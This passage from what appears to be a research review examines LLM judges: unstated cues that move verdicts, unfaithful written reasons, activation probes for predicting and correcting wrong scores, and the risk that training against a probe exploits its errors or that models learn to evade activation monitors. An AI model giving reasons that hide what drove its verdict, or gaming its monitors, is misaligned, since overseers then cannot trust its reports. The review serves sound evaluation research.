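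Nagilla and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a published autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The separation therefore appeared only with an autoencoder trained on the 2,000 solutions under study, and they attribute it to overfitting. They had no autoencoder trained on similar solutions that had not been selected by reward, so they could not tell how much the selection mattered.

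The same confusion could affect SARM, which reads its features at the end of an answer. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "numerical calculations and problem-solving", and all three of its published examples end by stating a final result. Two of them give 2,496 and 2,508 joules for what looks like the same problem, so at least one is wrong, yet the feature is active on both. An experimenter could test what the feature responds to by comparing its strength on correct solutions, on the same solutions with a wrong number in the last line, and on correct solutions cut off before the result. If it responds to finished solutions, it should stay active when the final number is wrong and become inactive when the result is missing.

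## Whether a judge's written reasons match its internals

Many judges explain their scores in plain English, while sparse features need interpretation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of judges, names explainability and scalability as their two key benefits.

Suppose the judge that gives the ice answer a 5 adds, "The explanation is correct but lacks detail." This may well be true, but the same answer got a 7 without the reviewer note, so the stated reason leaves out whatever lowered the score by two points. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that actually determined the output.

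### Cues that move verdicts without a mention

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached false labels to pairs of texts and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which text was better and why. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Some labels described who wrote the text, and others dated it to 1950 or 2025. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

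On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but in only 42 when the labels were swapped. The date therefore decided at least 30 verdicts. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points on the same test. Neither judge's reasons ever mentioned a label, for any cue. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which is weak evidence of bias because any change to a prompt can flip a few close verdicts.

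The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the written reasons could not have influenced the verdicts. A judge that reasons before deciding might behave differently.

A larger study with the same prompt format, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows results for the stories. A shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped. The other columns give the percentage of reasons that mentioned the label.

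| Judge | Date, shift | Date, mentioned | Education, shift | Education, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

These percentages could exaggerate the problem, because some reasons that don't mention a label accompany verdicts the label did not affect. For Qwen3 the exaggeration is small. A shift of 74 points means the education label decided at least 74 of the 100 pairs, which produced 148 of the 200 written reasons. Only 26 of the 200 reasons mentioned education, so at most 18% of those 148 could have acknowledged the label.

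The judges' reasons mentioned the date or education more often on ELI5. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and education in 58%, and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% and education in 76%. The other four judges never mentioned the date there and mentioned education in at most 7% of reasons. All six models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

A mention is also poor evidence that a cue had an effect. On ELI5, Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 46%, but their choices shifted by 0 and 3 points. (Verdicts that flipped in opposite directions would cancel in this measure, so some individual verdicts may have depended on the label.)

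Judges may be more likely to mention a cue that sounds like a legitimate reason. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges mentioned their preference for answers with citations, even fake ones, but not their preference for answers described as refined. An author's education may likewise seem relevant to a factual answer but not to a story.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied how a judge's explanation can change even when its verdict doesn't. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two paraphrases of one summary, with and without labels that attributed them to a language model or to older software. When the verdict stayed the same, the researchers reported a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpreted this as substantial rewriting.

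The figure of 0.78 is hard to accept. The distance is (1 − cosine)/2, so 0.78 would mean a cosine of −0.56 between the embeddings of two explanations for the same verdict on the same texts. When Tapwal and colleagues instead padded one summary with redundant words, the distance was 0.14 to 0.18. They also scored whether an explanation's wording was closer to the favoured label or the other one. Wording equally close to both should average about 0.5, and no judge scored above about 0.43.

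The proposed fix has the judge write notes with quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then rank them. In the test, judges first saw the wrong labels and then learned the right ones. After the correction, 76 to 85% of verdicts changed with the ordinary prompt, compared with 5 to 22% under the new procedure. Ties probably explain part of the improvement, because judges without labels called the paraphrases equal 82 to 94% of the time under the new procedure but almost never with the ordinary prompt. The study reports no confidence intervals.

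### Reasons that are sound but not faithful

Developers also train generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a preference. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a correct preference backed by unsound reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains against this by multiplying a reward for the correct preference by a reward for giving the same reasons people gave, so a correct preference with wrong reasons gets little reward. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need reference explanations. They sample several judgments with the same correct verdict, check how well each rationale supports that verdict, and train the model to prefer the judgments with better support.

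This training can improve the reasons without making them faithful. "Lacks detail" could be accurate, match what a human grader would write and support a score of 5, even if the judge still took off points because of the reviewer note. Checking the text alone can't reveal this.

Reasons written before the verdict may also fail to determine it. Haoran Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that check claims against evidence and answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but qualifies it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

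In one condition, the judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 claims labelled conflicting, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. The same happened in 23 of 33 cases for Claude Sonnet 5, and in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 for two open-weight judges. A judge can reasonably list weak evidence and then discount it. Also, nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels. Still, these lists don't fully explain the verdicts, because they don't show why one side won.

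### Checking a reason against the activations

Studies of written reasons examine text, while the mechanistic studies of judges by Xu and colleagues, Feldhus and colleagues, and Mukherjee and Sitaram examine ratings and verdicts. None of them compares a judge's rationale with the activations that produced the verdict it explains. The tools to do this exist, and the ice answer shows how an experimenter could combine them.

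The judge wrote that the answer lacks detail. An experimenter would first look for a direction that represents detail, using pairs of answers that differ in how fully they explain something and agree in length and tone as far as possible. Let u be this direction, scaled to length 1. The position of the activations along it is h · u. Suppose this is 3 in the run without the note and 1 in the run with it. The experimenter then resets it to its value in the clean run,

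h′ = h + (3 − 1)u

and lets the judge finish. The expected rating was 7.1 without the note and 5.35 with it.

If the reset raises the rating from 5.35 to nearly 7.1, the note made the judge represent the answer as less detailed, and that lowered the score. The written reason would then be incomplete, because it mentions this intermediate step but not the note that caused it. If the rating stays near 5.35, the judge's representation of detail probably had little to do with the drop. No experiment on the text alone could distinguish these cases, because the answer contains the same amount of detail in both runs.

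Pushing the activations beyond the clean value would not settle the matter, since that might raise any answer's score.

The experimenter would repeat the test on the factor the judge didn't mention, resetting the activations along a direction for the note. If this reset reversed much of the drop and the reset for detail reversed none of it, that would be good evidence that the stated reason doesn't explain the drop. Random directions and a direction for some other quality, such as clarity, would serve as controls. The directions for the note and for detail should be nearly perpendicular, because otherwise resetting one partly resets the other.

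Even then, the stated reason may correctly explain a different part of the score. A 7 is already three points below the maximum, and a lack of detail may account for those three points in both runs, while the further drop from 7 to 5 may have a different cause. A judge asked to explain its score cannot know whether the experimenter is asking why it gave a 5 rather than a 10 or a 5 rather than a 7. The judges' omissions in the labelling studies therefore show that their explanations were incomplete, but not that the qualities they praised had no influence.

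### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

When a judge writes its reasoning before its score, an experimenter can also test whether the score was settled before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a suitable probe for yes/no questions. It records the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, averages them separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and uses the difference between the averages as a direction. The probe then scores a new question by the cosine between the model's activations at that token and this direction.

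For a judge, the two groups would be answers it scored high and answers it scored low. Such a probe could succeed just by detecting good writing in the prompt, so the experimenter would have to compare it with a classifier trained on the text alone.

Random sampling also limits how well a probe can predict the score before the reasoning starts. If a judge scores the same prompt ten times and gives a 5 six times and a 7 four times, the activations before the reasoning are identical in all ten runs, so a probe at that position can be right in at most six of them. The choice between 5 and 7 must depend on what happens during the reasoning.

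To test whether the written reasoning affects the score, the experimenter could swap it between runs. The judge would receive the prompt with the note, followed by the reasoning it wrote without the note, cut off before any mention of a score. If the expected rating stays near 5.35, the note affects the score without going through the written reasoning. If it rises to about 7.1, the note affects the score by changing what the judge writes. The reasoning would then determine the score but could still be misleading, because the judge may write "lacks detail" only when the note is present and never mention the note.

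Experiments on other tasks suggest that a judge's written reasons will match its internals in some cases and not in others. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A linear probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the model answered, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. Steering along the decision direction flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. If a judge behaved this way, steering it toward a lower score could lead it to write criticisms that justify that score.

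*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU's relatively easy questions, probes predicted the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, well before a monitor reading the text could identify it. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor improved together as the reasoning went on.

*Why2Speak* (2026) provides a counterexample, from a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Probes predicted the decision with scores of 0.64 to 0.68 when applied a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, about the same as a classifier that saw only the text (0.631). At the end of the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976. The paper warns that a probe at that point may be reading the explanation the model has just written, so agreement between the probe and the explanation doesn't show that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it.

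Behavioural evidence suggests that writing reasons changes some judges' verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the same judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. Without explanations, many judges became less consistent. On harder comparisons, Qwen3-30B's results worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved. Weaker judges may therefore depend more on their written reasoning, although the extra text could help by giving them more computation, whatever reasons it contains.

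### Reasoning judges and closed judges

The main mechanistic studies, by Feldhus and colleagues, Vasava and Jiang, and Xu and colleagues, mostly examined judges that answered without reasoning first, not judges of this kind. Those judges have one position where the model has processed all of its input but hasn't yet generated any output, so the whole decision has to pass through that position.

With a reasoning judge, that position may not contain a verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) limited small judges to 10 tokens for a quick verdict, and the models that always reason first used all 10 before reaching one. Researchers can instead examine the position just before the eventual verdict, but by then the judge may have already written its decision. Haoran Xu recorded the probability of the verdict word in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, which wrote its reasoning first. The median was 1.000 and the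 lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 responses that took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely words. Xu concludes that the verdict word merely copies a decision the judge has already made in prose.

Patching at that last position would mostly reveal how the judge copies from its written reasoning. For the ice answer, it might find heads that carry "lacks detail" to the rating, but miss the earlier step where the note led the judge to write those words. An experimenter would have to search the whole reasoning for the decision, for instance by cutting it off after each sentence and sampling several endings. The sentence after which the endings consistently give a 5 would be a sensible place to start patching. But an edit there can change every later word, so each test needs many samples, and the two runs soon have no matching positions to copy activations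 between.

Outside researchers can send prompts to closed models and read the replies, but they can't record or edit activations, which rules out probing, patching and steering. Xu and colleagues, for instance, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini only through their scores. Published weights don't guarantee full access either. Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of their 50 main judges, the ones whose layers their software could edit within the available memory, and only read the outputs and activations of five larger judges. Haoran Xu had to run gpt-oss-120b through a different provider to get token probabilities, even though its weights are public.

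Behavioural tests can partly replace internal ones. Haoran Xu showed judges the same claims and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side despite conflicting evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Where they had correctly taken a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu notes that this shows what the judges can recognise when asked, not what they represented while deciding. Examining their activations could help settle that, but both judges are closed, and the two open-weight judges failed the checks he had set for the test to count.

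The labelling experiments offer a better opportunity to compare a judge's reasons with its internals. On ELI5, swapping the dates shifted the choices of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B by 37 points each. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons, while Llama never mentioned it. Both models have public weights, so an experimenter could test whether the date influences their verdicts in the same way internally and only their explanations differ.

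## Using internals to predict and correct wrong verdicts

People who rely on a judge need to know which verdicts to distrust and how to get better ones. Several groups have tried to use activations for this, and their results also provide evidence about what goes on inside a judge. A claim about a judge's internals gains support if it helps someone catch errors on new material, but how much support it gains depends on how many of those errors a simpler method would have caught.

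### Predicting which scores a cue has lowered

Xu and colleagues trained predictors to detect degraded scores using Llama-3.1-8B's activations just before it gives a rating. A score counts as degraded if it is at least one point below the judge's score for the same answer without the cue. For the ice answer, the predictor would have to flag the 5 using only the activations from the run with the note, without access to the 7.

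The simpler predictor is a logistic regression on the activations' positions along two bias directions at each layer. The more complex one combines many decision trees and also uses general statistics, such as the distance from typical clean activations. For comparison, GPT-4o mini read the answer and estimated whether a judge would mark it down. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen degraded score than to a randomly chosen sound one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

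| Predictor | Six benchmarks used in training | Three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text only | 0.638 | 0.624 |
| Logistic regression on bias directions | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Decision trees on all features | 0.902 | 0.751 |

The decision trees did best on new questions from familiar benchmarks but lost more accuracy on unseen benchmarks, probably because they had learned patterns specific to the training subjects. With five other choices of unseen benchmarks, the logistic regression scored between 0.80 and 0.83.

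Suppose 200 of 1,000 scores are degraded, and the predicted risks for degraded and sound scores follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.82, a threshold that wrongly flags 80 of the 800 sound scores would catch about 100 of the degraded ones. With the text detector's AUC of 0.62, the same number of false alarms would catch about 40.

The comparison with GPT-4o mini favours the activations, because the logistic regression was trained on examples of this judge's failures and GPT-4o mini was given none. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. The unseen benchmarks also contain the same seven cues as the training data. Some of these cues lower scores far more than others, so a predictor could do fairly well by learning each cue's usual effect and detecting which cue is present.

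Another missing baseline is a classifier given the judge's own rating or its probabilities. Xu and colleagues compared their predictors with other uses of the activations and with GPT-4o mini, but not with this. The predictor reads activations up to the last layer, where the rating is almost decided, and a rating of 3 is presumably more likely than an 8 to be a degraded score, so the predictor could be relying partly on the rating itself.

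### Predicting verdicts that depend on order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, asked whether activations from one run of a pairwise judge could predict that swapping the answers would change its choice. If so, a developer could run only the risky pairs in both orders. The task needs no human labels, because running a sample of pairs in both orders shows which verdicts flip. Their baseline included the judge's output.

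The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Verdicts flipped on 31 to 50% of the pairs. The judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score first, and a linear probe read the residual stream just before the verdict. The baseline combined the stated confidence, the gap between the two verdicts' logits, the difference in answer length and the judge's choice.

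The probes' AUC ranged from 0.62 for Llama to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, beating the baseline by 0.06 to 0.11. Their lead was 0.11 to 0.13 among pairs where the judge had made the same choice, so they were detecting more than which answer the judge was about to pick. Without retraining, the same probes had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons.

This is better evidence that activations add something beyond the output than a comparison with text alone would be. But the baseline was linear, so a more flexible combination of the same inputs might close part of the gap. Shaik and colleagues did not test a rule for choosing which pairs to run twice, or measure how much computation such a rule would save.

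A stable verdict can also be wrong. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap matched JudgeBench's labels 60 to 69% of the time, compared with 47 to 51% for verdicts given in the first order on pairs where the verdict flipped.

### Abstaining on doubtful cases

Sending doubtful verdicts to a human reviewer requires a confidence score for each verdict. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the probability that a reasoning judge's verdict is correct. Training minimised the squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong verdict therefore gives a squared error of 0.81, while 0.6 gives 0.36.

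The aim is calibration, meaning that about 80% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only 65% are, the error for that group is 0.15. For six judges tested on JudgeBench, which the probes had not seen in training, the average error ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 for the probes and from 0.11 to 0.26 for the confidence the judges stated in words. The probes also did better than measuring confidence by the agreement among ten sampled verdicts, and used about a tenth of the computation.

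On RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probes for all six judges, with calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.08 compared with 0.07 to 0.19. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are usually right on this easier benchmark, so the high confidence they usually state matches their accuracy, while the probes' confidence stays lower. A probe's confidence can therefore be systematically too low when the difficulty of the material changes.

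Mukherjee and Sitaram compared two signals for deciding when to abstain: their lens probe's confidence and the judge's verdict margin, which is how strongly the judge prefers one answer. The system keeps the most confident cases and abstains on the rest. They report an area under a curve that appears to be the average accuracy over every share of cases the system might keep. The table compares this average with accuracy when the system keeps every case.

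| Benchmark | Verdict, all cases | Verdict, with abstention | Probe, all cases | Probe, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.456 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.822 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.684 | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.921 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.815 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| MT-Bench | 0.697 | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.823 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.608 | 0.677 | 0.622 | 0.697 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.616 | 0.667 | 0.623 | 0.671 |
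| JudgeBench | 0.545 | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.563 | 0.592 |

On LLMBar, the probe's advantage with abstention is 0.39, but 0.30 of that was present before either method abstained. The judges were also wrong more often when their margin was large, so keeping their most confident verdicts lowered accuracy. On the other seven benchmarks, the gains from abstaining were within about 0.02 of each other for the verdict and the probe. If this reading of the area is right, most of the benefit comes from the probe's better choices, and the judge's own margin is usually about as good as the probe at identifying doubtful cases.

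Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for a confidence threshold that would give at least 90% accuracy. Under that requirement, a system could decide every RewardBench 2 case and 88% of the easy RewardBench cases by itself, but it would have to leave every case in the harder, subjective sets to people.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that checks factual answers searches the web when it is uncertain, then judges again. It refers the case to a person only if it is still uncertain. Searching would help when the judge lacks a fact, but probably not when a reviewer note lowers the score of an answer the judge could otherwise assess correctly.

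### Reading the judge or retraining it

Since a probe needs human labels, a developer could use the same labels to fine-tune the judge instead. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the two approaches on Mistral-Small-24B, using 3,349 labelled pairs for training and another 590 for testing. Fine-tuning updated all 23.6 billion of the judge's parameters, while the lens probe had only 41 parameters to train and left the judge unchanged. In the table, the base judge's accuracy on LLMBar is calculated from the other figures.

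| Benchmark (test pairs) | Base judge | Full fine-tune | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (225) | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.893 |
| LLMBar (47) | 0.51 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| JudgeBench (93) | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (225) | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| All (590) | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The probe got about 31 more pairs right than the base judge, and about 24 of those were in RewardBench 2. Answer length alone predicts 96% of that benchmark's labels, so length may explain much of the improvement.

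The fine-tuned judge did poorly because of the safety pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. Without them, it beat the base judge by 0.025. Mukherjee and Sitaram used standard settings without tuning them, and say that the training mainly taught the judge to answer in the expected format. They don't claim that a probe beats a well-tuned fine-tune.

LoRA, a different kind of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights fixed, beat the probe. With 256 labels, averaged over four judges and three benchmarks, accuracy was 0.550 for the original verdict, 0.634 for the probe and 0.724 for LoRA. On LLMBar the figures were 0.437, 0.774 and 0.881. Neither method improved on the original verdict on JudgeBench. On PKU-SafeRLHF, LoRA raised accuracy from 0.667 to 0.753, while the probe lowered it to 0.592, which Mukherjee and Sitaram describe as flat.

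Changing the prompt is an even simpler fix. Across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, telling the judge to ignore length and position raised accuracy from 0.568 to 0.617, while the probe reached 0.682. The probe's lead came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 0.01 to 0.05 lower than that of the original verdict and the simpler fixes. This matches the surface-confound score, which predicts little gain where length is a weak predictor of the labels.

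### Training a model on the probe's choices

Developers often use a judge's verdicts as training data, so better verdicts could produce a better model. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same answer pairs in three ways: with the judge's verdicts, a probe's predictions and the benchmark's labels. They then trained small models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often each trained model matched the benchmark's labels on held-out pairs.

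| Benchmark and judge | Trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

In the first row, the probe's labels closed about 90% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on the benchmark's labels. The judge's verdicts were right on only 53% of these training pairs, so the model learned almost nothing useful from them. On RewardBench 2 the gains were 0.01 to 0.03, and a repeat of the last row showed no gain. That row's gain rose to 0.029 when the training set was cut to 512 or 256 pairs, but was 0.023 at 128.

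The LLMBar result comes from 80 test pairs, and a rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores about 0.80 on that benchmark. A model that learned only to prefer short answers would do about as well as the one trained on the probe's labels. The test also measures only how a model ranks existing answers. Having people compare the answers the model writes would be a better test of its usefulness.

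### Useful predictions and correct explanations

A predictor that detects the note and flags the ice answer's score would work equally well whether the note lowers the judge's internal estimate of quality or changes only the rating.

Xu and colleagues' results show that a predictor need not depend much on a particular explanation. A logistic regression on general principal components, which don't single out the bias directions, reached an AUC of 0.837 on the full test set, while the version with the bias directions reached 0.854. Shi and colleagues likewise used sparse features to find influential training pairs without showing how a reward model scores an answer.

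Correctly identifying the cause of a bias and removing it also may not make a judge more accurate. Removing the length direction from judges greatly reduced their length bias but left their agreement with people unchanged. A judge that doesn't know enough physics to tell which of two explanations of ice is right still won't be able to tell after it stops favoring the longer one.

Successfully predicting or correcting wrong verdicts supports a causal explanation when competing explanations predict different results. For the ice answer, replacing the rating with a probe's estimate of quality should correct the score only if the note did not change the judge's own estimate. A predictor can also be tested on cues it was not trained on. If one trained only on reviewer notes could predict which answers lose points for a missing citation, the two cues would probably affect the judge in similar ways.

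### The cost of using a probe

Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe needs access to the judge's weights and two runs per pair, the same number of runs as averaging the verdict over both orders. The lens probe takes up 164 bytes, compared with 94 gigabytes for the fully fine-tuned judge.

Probes for human preferences transfer poorly between benchmarks, so each kind of material needs its own labelled examples. The number needed depends on the property being probed. When *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 examples to 80, probes for harmful replies and high-stakes situations lost a few hundredths of AUC, but probes for whether an assistant had followed instructions lost up to 0.21. LLMBar's labels also measure instruction following, so probes for judges may be among those that need more examples.

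*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that developers already use probes in production for another purpose, detecting misuse. It also finds that small numerical differences between computing setups do no harm when a probe reads a fixed prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors as attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so no second language model has to read the whole text.

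Radharapu and colleagues, all at Meta, argue that their confidence probes are practical for judges in production. But as of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly described running such a check on the judges or reward models in its own evaluation or training pipeline, and the evidence for judges still comes from benchmarks.

### Optimising against a probe

A probe that works on a benchmark can fail once another model is trained to raise the probe's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this problem for reward models. Training changes which answers the model writes, so it may produce answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, and the reward model may be less accurate on them.

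Even simple selection can favor a scorer's rare mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, but the probe scores it above every good answer. If a developer samples 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a bad answer is about 1%. With the same probe and 2,000 samples, it is about 86%.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learned verifier selected answers from increasingly large sets of candidates. The verifier's score for the selected answer kept rising, but the true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When answers were selected by executing them instead, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83. A probe on a judge is also a learned scorer, so selecting answers by its score could similarly favor those it overrates, though the experiment did not test such a probe.

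Using a probe on the judge's activations instead of relying on its verdicts doesn't remove this risk. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning can learn to evade some monitors that read their activations. In that case, training changes the monitored model itself. If the judge is frozen, the model in training can affect the probe only through the text it writes, which may make evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

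Mukherjee and Sitaram's DPO experiment does little to test whether a model would learn to exploit the probe, because the probe never scores new answers from the model being trained. A harder test would train a model on a probe's scores over many rounds and have people regularly grade the answers the probe rates highest. If the probe's scores kept rising while the human grades fell, the model would have learned to exploit the probe's errors.
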